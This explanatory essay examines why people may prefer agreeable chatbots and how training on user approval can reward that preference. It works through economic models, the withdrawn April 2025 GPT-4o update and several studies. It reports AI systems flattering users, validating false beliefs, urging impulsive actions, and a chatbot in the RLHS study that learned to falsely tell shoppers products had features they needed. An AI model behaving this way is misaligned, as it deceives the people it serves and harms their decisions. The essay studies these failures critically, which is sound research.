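No published study has tested how chatbot users respond to an announced future price. The nearest evidence comes from *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which asked 69 paying ChatGPT users what they would do if the price rose by 25 percent. About 44 percent would keep their plan, 22 percent would downgrade, 20 percent would switch to a competitor and 15 percent would stop using AI tools. These answers are hypothetical and concern the whole service rather than its agreeableness. They also don't cover the period between the announcement and the price rise, which is the period that matters for testing rational addiction.

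OpenAI accidentally came close to running the test. Its GPT-4o model had become associated with flattery, and in April 2025 the company withdrew an update that made the model too agreeable. OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and restored it after users objected (*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, 2026). On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced in its *Model Release Notes* that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13.

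Losing access is like facing a price too high to pay, so users who planned ahead and saw the model's affirmation as habit-forming would have used it less during those 15 days. OpenAI's usage records could show whether use fell, but the company does not appear to have published them.

The records would need careful reading, because the people still using GPT-4o were probably unusually attached to it. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and older models* reports that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day by the time its retirement was announced. These users had also lost it once before, so some may have begun preparing to lose it again much earlier. GPT-4o also differed from its successors in ways besides how much it agreed with people.

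### Paying for frankness, and setting the tone in advance

When Allcott and colleagues offered participants limits on their social media apps, 89 percent used them. Nobody seems to have offered AI users a similar limit on how much a chatbot agrees with them, or measured what they would pay for a usage limit or a frank mode. Conlon and Schwardmann let participants choose between chatbots but did not ask them to pay.

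In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four unlabeled models and state the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each. People offered $0.33 to $0.43 more a week for two models trained on users' ratings than for the ordinary version. The trained models were more sycophantic, by half a point on a ten-point scale, but their answers were also longer and more specific.

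A rough calculation suggests that sycophancy accounts for only a small part of the extra payment. At a given length, each additional point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher on a 100-point scale, so half a point corresponds to about 1.1. The trained models scored 4.3 and 5.8 points above the ordinary one. If the same proportions apply to price, people would pay 8 or 9 cents a week for the extra sycophancy. This estimate relies on correlations and on payments nobody had to make, but such a small amount is little indication of a craving.

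Tone settings are the closest thing to a commitment that many users already have. ChatGPT users can select a personality such as Friendly, which OpenAI says applies to all their chats. But a user who wants sympathy can override the setting with a one-sentence instruction during a conversation. The setting also concerns style, and an assistant with a blunt style can still take the user's side. There seem to be no published figures on how many people use these settings or how often they override them. The override rate would be more useful, especially if it showed that people who chose a critical personality when calm tended to drop it after an argument.

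In a programming course described in *Self-Regulated Personal Contracts as a Harm Reduction Approach to Generative AI* (2026), students tried to bind themselves by writing guidelines for their own use of AI, which they reviewed after each midterm. Of 185 students, 21 reported abandoning their guidelines under pressure and 23 reported forgetting about them. One said they turned to AI when they had started an assignment too late.

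Writing the guidelines was part of the course, so it doesn't show that students wanted to be restrained. Breaking the guidelines later is consistent with present bias, but a student with a deadline in two hours also has a better reason to save time than the same student had in week 2. A change of mind is a self-control failure only if the person had already considered the circumstances that led to it.

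### Advance and immediate choices

Yu and colleagues also compared intentions with behavior. They asked one group of people whether they would prefer to do each of 24 short tasks alone or with AI, and had a separate group do some of the tasks with AI available.

| Tasks | Said they would use AI | Used AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easier | 20% | 38% |
| Harder | 46% | 57% |
| All | 33% | 47% |

If AI spares people effort now, present bias could explain why they use it more than they say they would. People also overestimated AI's speed, expecting it to save 56 seconds per task when it saved about 8. That can't easily explain the gap, because both samples presumably shared the belief, so it should have raised intentions as well as use. The gap might instead arise because the people doing the tasks had a chatbot in front of them, which cued them to use it.

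But the comparison is between different people, so we can't say that anyone changed their mind. The tasks also included sums such as 27 + 56, where using AI does little harm later. For agreeable answers, no one appears to have compared what people want in advance with what the same people ask for in the moment. This is the most serious gap in the evidence, because that comparison would best separate a self-control failure from a stable preference.

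### What users approve of and what they regret

All of these studies recruited people for an experiment or a survey, or observed a single course. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead examined ordinary conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. A version of Claude checked each conversation for a risk of distorting the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Such a risk could arise if Claude confirmed a delusion, ruled on whether a user's partner was abusive, or wrote romantic messages for the user to send word for word.

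The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. Moderate or severe risks were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8 percent. When beliefs were at risk, it was usually because Claude had validated what the user already thought.

Sharma and colleagues then looked at conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average when the user seemed to have acted against their own values or adopted a value judgment that was not really theirs. Some users had sent a message Claude drafted and immediately regretted it. But the share remained above average when the user had adopted a false belief.

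Some people with false beliefs had also acted on them, by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators, and most still thought they were right. Acting on bad advice therefore seems to lower ratings only when users recognize the mistake.

The low ratings are partly a product of the method, because Sharma and colleagues used expressions of regret to identify the harmful actions. We also can't infer how often people regret following such advice. The study doesn't compare these ratings with how the same users would have rated a franker answer. Signs of actual harm were rare in the ordinary conversations (0.018 percent for actions and 0.048 percent for beliefs), but many users who regretted a message would have had no reason to return and tell Claude.

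The researchers also tested whether a preference model trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers favored risky ones. They selected 360 artificial prompts likely to elicit risky answers and had Claude write 32 responses to each. The model then picked the best response from samples of different sizes. The share of risky answers among its picks changed little as the samples grew, which suggests that it had no strong preference for or against them.

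This preference model did not show the clear tilt seen in users' thumbs-up ratings, but it did not correct for that tilt either. Its training also rewarded honesty and harmlessness, so it does not measure only what users like. The classifier also labeled responses inconsistently, which could have hidden a small effect.

### Three reasons for the same regret

Regret does not establish a self-control failure, because it also fits other accounts. Suppose three users each get an agreeable answer about an angry email. Each gains 6 units of satisfaction today, sends the email and loses 8 units next week.

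One user has present bias and knew how much harm the email would do. Another trusted the assistant and expected a loss of only 2 units. The third thought the email had a 50% chance of doing no harm, which made the agreeable answer worth 6 − (0.95 × 0.5 × 8) = +2.2. If that estimate was right, this user made a reasonable choice and was unlucky. All three end up at −1.6, and all three might later write that they should never have listened.

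These three users would behave differently the next time. The user with present bias would choose frankness if asked a week ahead, then change their mind on the day. The user who trusted the assistant would now want frankness both in advance and on the day. The gambler might reasonably take the same bet again. Sharma and colleagues analyzed each conversation separately, so they couldn't see what users chose next.

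Some of the regret may be about Claude's drafting rather than self-control. In the study's summaries, users who had sent messages Claude had drafted said things like "it wasn't me", by which they seem to have meant that the words didn't sound like them.

The people who adopted false beliefs and stayed satisfied are more informative. Mistaken trust explains them best, because they had not discovered any error. Someone who knowingly accepts later harm for comfort today is more likely to notice the harm when it arrives.

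### Cues and disclosure

Sharma and colleagues found that risky conversations were more common when users seemed vulnerable, for instance because of a relationship crisis. Distress could be a cue, but it could also make comfort more valuable or lead Claude to respond differently. No published experiment seems to have varied a cue and then let people choose between agreeable and frank answers.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested disclosure directly by putting warning labels above a flattering chatbot. People became slightly less willing to return, which fits mistaken trust, but they felt just as understood, which fits enjoyment of affirmation. The label that mentioned harm also lowered their ratings of the answers' quality by 0.14 standard deviations. If mistaken trust explained the whole preference, we would expect a convincing warning to reduce it much more, but these warnings may not have convinced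 people.

### An experiment that could separate the accounts

A single experiment could test the accounts against each other. Researchers would give regular AI users an assistant with an agreeable mode and a frank mode, matched for warmth, length and the amount of information. For eight weeks, participants would bring it their own personal problems. Researchers would randomly assign them to one of five groups:

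- In the comparison group, people pick a mode at the start of each conversation.
- In the charge group, people also pick each time, but learn in week 3 that agreeable mode will cost money from week 6.
- In the advance group, people pick a mode every Sunday for the following week.
- In the group without cues, the assistant sends no notifications and never opens with a compliment.
- In the disclosure group, people first see how agreeable mode answers the other person in their own quarrel.

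The main outcome would be the share of conversations in agreeable mode. For the charge group, only weeks 3 to 5, when the mode is still free, would count. The table shows how each group should differ from the comparison group.

| Account | Charge announced | Mode chosen in advance | Cues removed | Flattery disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational addiction | Less agreeable mode before the charge begins | No change | No change | No change |
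| Present bias | Less, but only if affirmation is habit-forming | Less | No change | No change |
| Cue-triggered choice | Slightly less, in cold mode | Less | Less | Little change |
| Mistaken trust | No change | No change | No change | Much less |
| Enjoyment of affirmation | No change | No change | No change | Little change, unless users need to believe the praise |

Suppose people in the comparison group used agreeable mode in 55 percent of conversations, and people in the advance group picked it for 35 percent. That 20-point difference would be hard to explain as a stable taste. To find out whether users want to be restrained, researchers could then let the advance group choose between a Sunday setting they can override and one they can't. A planner would have no reason to prefer the one they can't override.

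If people simply enjoy affirmation, little should change in any group. An experiment with too few people would also find no differences, so it could seem to confirm this explanation by accident. If each person made one choice and about half chose agreeable mode, researchers would need roughly 1,600 people per group, or 8,000 in all, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points. Having each person make repeated choices would reduce the number somewhat.

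Researchers can turn off notifications and compliments for the cue group, but they can't prevent quarrels, which may be the strongest cue and are often why the user opened the assistant. A null result would therefore rule out only the cues that a company controls, however many participants the study had.

A more efficient design would assign each of the four changes by a separate coin toss, so that one person might face both an announced charge and a disclosure. Every participant would then contribute to all four comparisons, so about 3,200 people would be enough to detect the same difference. Researchers could also see how the changes interact, although measuring this precisely would require more people. Cues would be the better explanation if people chose frankness on Sundays and agreement on the spot only while the notifications and compliments continued, whereas present bias would be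 more likely if the pattern persisted after they stopped.

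## What each account implies for training on user approval

Until someone runs such an experiment, developers have to decide how far to trust users' approval without knowing the reasons for it, and the accounts imply conflicting answers.

### How approval becomes a reward

Developers often collect approval by asking people to choose between two answers to the same request. They then fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score *r*. The usual assumption, called the Bradley-Terry model, is that the chance of someone choosing answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

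P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

Rearranging gives the gap in scores that a given split of choices implies:

*r*(A) − *r*(B) = ln(P / (1 − P))

If 62 percent of people choose the agreeable answer over the frank one, the agreeable answer scores higher by ln(0.62 / 0.38), or about 0.49. The formula uses only the percentages, so the gap is the same whether those people planned ahead, gave in to temptation or mistook flattery for accuracy. The gap also doesn't measure how much the choice mattered to them.

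Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If the penalty has strength λ, training that reaches the optimum multiplies the odds of an agreeable answer by exp(0.49/λ). Suppose the original model gave agreeable and frank answers equally often. With a λ of 1, training makes 62 percent of its answers agreeable, matching the split among users. With a λ of 0.1, it makes 99 percent of them agreeable, and the 38 percent of users who preferred frank answers rarely get one.

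### Agreement in the preference data

The tilt toward agreement is smaller in real preference data than in this example. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) analyzed 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset collected by Anthropic. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and the paper estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the top one. But people also favored truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. A shift from 50 to 56 percent corresponds to a score gap of 0.24.

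Matching a user's beliefs is often the right thing to do, so this result doesn't show how much people reward flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), used an AI grader to judge how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. It covered HH-RLHF and two other datasets.

| Dataset | Who chose | More agreeable answer preferred | Less agreeable answer preferred | Implied score gap |
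|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, choosing as if they had written the requests | 35.5% | 24.9% | 0.35 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of an open site for comparing models | 28.4% | 19.8% | 0.36 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | 0.10 |

In the remaining comparisons, the two answers were equally agreeable. The last column shows the result of applying the Bradley-Terry formula to the comparisons where one was more agreeable. It is only a rough guide to the reward for agreement, because the answers also differed in other ways, such as length and quality.

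The preference for agreement was often largest when the user was right. When users made invalid claims about morality or their dealings with other people, people on Chatbot Arena favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly disfavored it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the instructions and the choice of annotators explain part of this difference. They recommend recruiting more representative annotators and rebalancing the data so that it doesn't reward agreement where users need correction. Even if the agreement in the training data is mostly deserved, a model may learn from it that agreement is rewarded in general.

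The effects of optimizing for approval are also less predictable than the formula suggests. When Sharma and colleagues generated up to 32 answers to each prompt and kept the one that Claude 2's preference model scored highest, two of their three measures of sycophancy fell, but two rose during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before this training, so approval can't have been the only cause.

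### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The best-documented case of training on user approval going wrong in a product is the GPT-4o update of April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. In its early assessment, this and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

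In a small trial before the launch, users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI's launch process had no specific test for sycophancy, and the company decided to launch based on the users' response. It finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28.

Because OpenAI changed several things at once, we can't say how much of the problem came from the thumbs-up data. The trial is more informative because it shows users' first reactions can favor a version the company regrets within days. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawal, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. It later committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behavior even when trial results look good.

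Sharma and colleagues write in their 2026 study of Claude conversations that human feedback is still central to this stage of training, although developers now also use examples generated from written principles. They warn that most preference datasets capture short-term preferences. They think users' high ratings of risky conversations could reflect these short-term preferences, which would be close to a self-control failure, or a lasting desire to defer, which would be close to rational demand.

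Replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't necessarily remove the pressure to agree. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using judges instructed to emphasize values such as supportiveness and empathy. It gave undeserved agreement about 3 percentage points more often than models whose judges were told to de-emphasize those values. The researchers had picked these values because they expected this effect. When they chose values at random, some increased undeserved agreement and others reduced it.

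### One dataset, opposite effects on welfare

Suppose the 62 percent who chose the agreeable answer are a mixture of two users from earlier examples. The planners face a later harm of 5 units and gain 1.25 from the answer. The present-biased users face a later harm of 8 units and lose 1.6, by the standard they would apply in advance. If *s* is the share of present-biased users, the average effect on these people is

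1.25(1 − *s*) − 1.6*s* = 1.25 − 2.85*s*

This turns negative once *s* exceeds about 44 percent, but the reward model gives the agreeable answer the same 0.49 advantage above and below that threshold.

The threshold is far lower if training leads the assistant to give everyone the agreeable answer. Suppose the 38 percent who chose frankness would also each lose 1.6 units from the agreeable answer. The average effect on all users is then 0.62 × (1.25 − 2.85*s*) − (0.38 × 1.6), which is negative once *s* exceeds about 9 percent.

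A company could estimate *s* by asking a sample of users to choose in advance. In this example, only the planners would still pick the agreeable answer. If the share picking it fell from 62 percent to below about 35 percent, the people who chose it on the spot would be worse off for it on average.

Time spent with a product is equally ambiguous. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, the user has a reflective side that knows when it has had enough and an impulsive side that sometimes carries on anyway. Suppose a user wants five items a visit on average, each worth 0.5 units more than the best other use of the time, so that a visit is worth 2.5 units. The platform then changes its content and records visits lengthening to six items, whether or not the user wanted the sixth. If the user did want it, the visit is now worth 3 units. If the impulsive side merely kept going, the sixth item adds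 no value and wastes time worth 1 unit, so the visit is worth 1.5.

If the platform keeps strengthening the impulsive pull, visits lengthen until they average 7.5 items and are worth nothing to the user. Beyond that point, a user who foresees how a visit will go stops visiting. Engagement can therefore rise steadily until the user suddenly quits.

### Signals that could tell users apart

A developer could collect signals besides a user's immediate choice. The table shows what each signal would reveal about four users who all immediately choose the agreeable answer. It assumes that people weigh past pleasure and present harm fairly when they look back.

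| User | Choice a week ahead | Judgment after the consequences | Choice after seeing how the assistant flatters | Actual value of the agreeable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with a later harm of 5 | Agreeable | Agreeable | Agreeable | +1.25 |
| Present-biased user with a later harm of 8 | Frank | Frank | Agreeable | −1.6 |
| Hot-mode user with a later harm of 8 | Frank | Frank | Agreeable | −1.6 |
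| Trusting user with a later harm of 8 | Agreeable | Frank, if they notice the harm | Frank | −1.6 |

Advance choices don't distinguish the planner from the trusting user, and disclosure doesn't distinguish the planner from the two users with self-control problems. Only a judgment made after the consequences distinguishes the planner from all three, and for the trusting user it works only if the harm is discovered.

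### If the demand is rational

If users plan ahead, or enjoy affirmation and understand its downsides, their choices are a fair guide to their interests. Developers would then need to correct only for harm to others. If the angry email also harms the colleague by 2 units, the planner's gain of 1.25 becomes an overall loss of 0.75, and the user's rating will not include that harm.

Even then, a thumbs-up may be the wrong signal, because it can record enjoyment instead of choice. A patient planner facing a later harm of 8 units would choose the frank answer, but might truthfully say that the agreeable one was 6 units more pleasant. Developers should therefore ask which answer people would choose to receive, considering its consequences, rather than which one they liked.

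### If users are present-biased

Present bias doesn't affect which answer a user chooses a week in advance, so developers could rely on those choices without knowing how biased each user is.

Advance choices would be far scarcer than thumbs-up ratings, but a small sample could still be useful. Kleinberg and colleagues similarly suggest that a platform can use satisfaction surveys to find out where engagement is a good guide to welfare, then rely on its much larger behavioral data in those cases.

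This rule favors the earlier self, and that needs a justification. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes a criterion that favors neither self. It ranks one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. For the user with a β of 0.7, the criterion ranks neither option above the other when the later harm is between about 6.3 and 9 units, because the advance choice and the choice on the day conflict in that range.

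Some people would say that the advance choice is wiser because the user is not yet tempted, while others would say that only someone in the middle of a quarrel knows what comfort is worth. Bernheim and Rangel argue that asking users which choice to follow won't settle this, because they would have to answer in advance, and so from the same perspective as the advance choice. A developer who trains on advance choices is therefore making a value judgment, though perhaps a reasonable one.

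### If cues trigger the choice

Bernheim and Rangel are more willing to discard a choice when the person has misperceived the options. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left. They know that traffic comes from the right and don't want to be hit, so nobody would treat the step as a preference. Bernheim and Rangel call such situations suspect, and define a mistake as a choice made in a suspect situation that conflicts with the person's choices in other situations. They also treat drug use in response to cues as suspect, and would judge it by what addicts choose when they commit themselves beforehand.

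For AI training, this would mean leaving out ratings that users gave in hot mode. Developers can't observe hot mode directly, but an imperfect filter might be enough. Suppose a user is in hot mode half the time, and always chooses the agreeable answer in that mode and the frank one otherwise. In the raw data, the choices split evenly and the score gap is zero. If a filter removed 80 percent of the hot-mode choices, and 10 percent of the others by mistake, 18 percent of the remaining choices would be agreeable. The score gap would then be 1.5 in favor of the frank answer.

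The filter can't distinguish a hot-mode mistake from a good reason for wanting comfort. In the earlier examples, a frank answer after a quarrel would leave the hot-mode user 1.6 units better off and the user whose tastes had changed 1.4 units worse off. Discarding everything people choose after a quarrel would help on average only if more than about 47 percent of those people were in hot mode. Bernheim and Rangel would use evidence from psychology and neuroscience to decide which situations are suspect, but there is hardly any such evidence for agreeable AI.

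### If users mistake agreement for accuracy

If people prefer agreeable AI because of mistaken trust, training on approval needs better-informed raters. Sharma and colleagues showed crowdworkers two replies to someone who had stated a misconception. One agreed persuasively, and the other corrected the person and explained why. The crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The misconception was someone else's, so enjoyment of being affirmed can't explain their errors. Mistaken trust alone can therefore put false agreement into the training data.

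The preference model behind Claude 2 had the same weakness. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored persuasive agreement above an explained correction 45 percent of the time. It scored agreement above a bare correction in 95 percent of all cases, though this may be partly because it gave lower scores to answers with no explanation.

Giving raters time and sources to check claims would help with factual questions. For personal advice about a quarrel, developers could show raters how the assistant answers the other person. Checking only whether each statement is true would miss an assistant that flatters users by selecting facts. Chandra and colleagues found that such an assistant could still mislead their simulated users.

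### If training changes users' tastes

The rules so far assume that users' tastes stay the same while developers measure them. If affirmation is habit-forming, an assistant trained on approval may create some of the demand it then satisfies.

Suppose the level of agreement users like best, on a scale from 0 to 10, is 5 plus 0.4 times the level they are used to. A company starts its assistant at level 5 and retrains it to match each new measurement of what users prefer. The level rises to 7, then 7.8, then 8.12, and eventually settles at about 8.3. Each retraining gives users what they want at the time, and they are satisfied, but people who had never got used to affirmation would have preferred 5.

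Long-term satisfaction would not reveal this, particularly if a company measured it by return visits, which habit also increases. The company could test for it better by giving a random group of users a less agreeable version for a few months and then asking what they prefer. In the example, people who had spent that time at level 5 would want 7, while everyone else would want 8.3. The three-week study of sycophantic assistants found little sign of growing demand, so this is still a possibility for developers to test rather than a known effect.

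### Feedback after the consequences

Hindsight could in principle expose several kinds of mistake, so researchers have tried training on it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLHS* that someone who rates advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and that the assistant can influence this prediction. Training on such ratings gives the assistant an incentive to raise expectations. Their method shows raters a simulated outcome before they rate the advice. They argue that even an inaccurate simulation helps if it doesn't depend on what the assistant said, because the assistant then gains nothing by exaggerating.

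In their main test, a chatbot helped a shopper, played by a larger language model, choose among three products. The chatbot could see each product's features, but the shopper could not. A shopper who bought nothing scored 0, and one whose purchase lacked a required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored between 0 and 1, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable option. The larger model also simulated the outcome and supplied the feedback, and the researchers collected 11,000 comparisons for each task.

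With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while the shoppers' actual results got worse. In one example, the chatbot falsely said two televisions had the 8K resolution a customer needed. The researchers then had 200 people use chatbots trained in the two ways.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
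| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual result (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost the same, so a company that relied on them would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot.

However, this is evidence only about mistaken trust. The shoppers wanted accurate information and the chatbot misled them. None knowingly chose comfort over accuracy, and the consequence they faced was learning whether a product had a certain feature. On a separate benchmark, hindsight training lowered a measure of sycophancy only slightly, from 0.685 to 0.667, while training on immediate feedback raised it to 0.700.

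The method would also be harder to apply to a quarrel. Liang and colleagues propose leaving the conversation out of the information the simulation uses, to keep it independent. Facts about a product are available elsewhere, but when the subject is an angry email, almost everything the developer knows about the colleague comes from the user's side of the conversation. The simulated colleague might therefore be as unreasonable as the user believes.

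Waiting for real consequences avoids this problem. For *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot conversation and then monitors their browsing for a related event. For example, if someone asks about travel and later receives a booking confirmation, the extension asks whether they would now rate the advice differently. In a two-week trial with eight people, it recorded 182 conversations and obtained follow-ups for 71. Ratings of trust changed significantly, mostly downward, often because people had checked the advice against other sources.

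This shows little more than that the approach is feasible. If the ratings of the six qualities were independent, chance alone would produce at least one result as strong as the one for trust about a quarter of the time. The follow-ups also depend on an event that the software can detect, such as a booking that produces an email. The method would therefore tend to miss gradual changes, such as a friendship slowly cooling, where flattery does the most lasting harm.

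### Hindsight has its own biases

People looking back on a choice have already had the pleasure and now face the harm, so they may have the opposite bias from people choosing in the moment. Suppose the planner gains 6 units this week and loses 5 the next. If they give last week's pleasure only 80 percent of its weight, they calculate 4.8 − 5 = −0.2 and regret a choice that was good for them. We can't correct for this by watching what they choose, because people can't make choices about the past.

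Hindsight can also penalize reasonable gambles. In the earlier example, where the email had a 50 percent chance of doing no harm, the agreeable answer was worth 2.2 units on average. Afterward, half of these users are 6 units better off and half are 1.6 worse off. If each group votes for the answer it now wishes it had received, the votes split evenly and the agreeable answer gets no advantage. Asking people how much better or worse off they are would preserve more information than a vote, but it means measuring well-being directly, which Bernheim thinks runs into serious conceptual difficulties.

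### Overriding what users want

All of these corrections let a developer disregard a user's choice. A company that discards approval as the product of temptation might be protecting its users, or it might be imposing its own idea of how people should take criticism. This paternalism objection is hard to dismiss because researchers have not shown that most people who choose agreeable answers would choose differently if they decided in advance.

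Under Bernheim and Rangel's standard, a developer may set aside a choice only with specific evidence that the person misunderstood the options, and should then rely on the same person's other choices. They reserve fuller paternalism for cases where nearly all of a person's choices are suspect, such as severe dementia or early childhood. By this standard, a developer could justify correcting for mistaken trust on current evidence, since raters demonstrably prefer some false answers, but the case for discarding supposedly hot-mode choices is much weaker.

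Leaving approval uncorrected also makes some users worse off. In the mixture of planners and present-biased users, each present-biased user loses 1.6 units if the assistant follows on-the-spot choices, and each planner loses 1.25 if it gives everyone frank answers. Developers could reduce this conflict by using approval to train how warm or gentle the assistant is, and informed judgments to train its verdicts and choice of facts. The experiment that separated validation from one-sided facts suggested that users might lose little by this.

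If users choose an assistant on first impressions, a company that trains on hindsight could lose them to one that trains on immediate approval. That disadvantage may be small, since the honest shopping chatbot scored only 0.05 points lower at first, and Conlon and Schwardmann found no demand for more agreement than ordinary assistants already provide. How a company earns money could matter too, because people usually decide whether to renew a subscription at a calmer moment than when they ask about a quarrel. Renewals may therefore be closer to an advance choice than daily use is. Kleinberg and colleagues similarly advise platforms to track how many people come as well as how long they stay, because longer visits by fewer people suggest that users are staying longer than they want to.

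### Letting users choose the tone in advance

Users could also decide for themselves. After the GPT-4o withdrawal, OpenAI said that no single default could suit 500 million weekly users and that it would let people choose among several personalities.

If demand is rational, letting users choose between agreeable and frank answers is useful, and they don't need a way to lock the setting. Suppose the 62 percent who prefer agreeable answers each gain 1.25 units from them, and the other 38 percent would each lose 1.6. Compared with giving everyone frank answers, giving everyone agreeable ones brings an average gain of 0.17 units, while letting each person choose brings 0.78.

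For present-biased users, the setting works only if changes take effect after a delay. The delay would also help someone in hot mode, but it would hurt a user who has just had bad news and has a good reason to want comfort. Developers could let each user choose whether to have the delay, but this would mainly protect people who already know their weakness.

Letting users choose an assistant's tone does little for those who mistake agreement for accuracy, because they would pick the agreeable assistant even in advance. It would help to show them, before they choose, how each setting responds to each side's account of the same quarrel. If affirmation is habit-forming, when users choose also matters, because new and regular users may want different things.

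When an assistant infers a setting from what it has stored about a user, instead of letting the user choose it, the assistant may become more agreeable without anyone asking for it. In tests on 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user directly before a question raised undeserved agreement by about 7 percentage points.

The setting could also provide evidence about the default. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if more users turn on self-control features as a platform optimizes for engagement, the extra engagement is probably bad for them. Similarly, if more users locked in frankness after each round of training on approval, the developer would have good reason to think the training was making them worse off. If few did, the developer would learn much less, because people who trust the flattery would never look for the setting.
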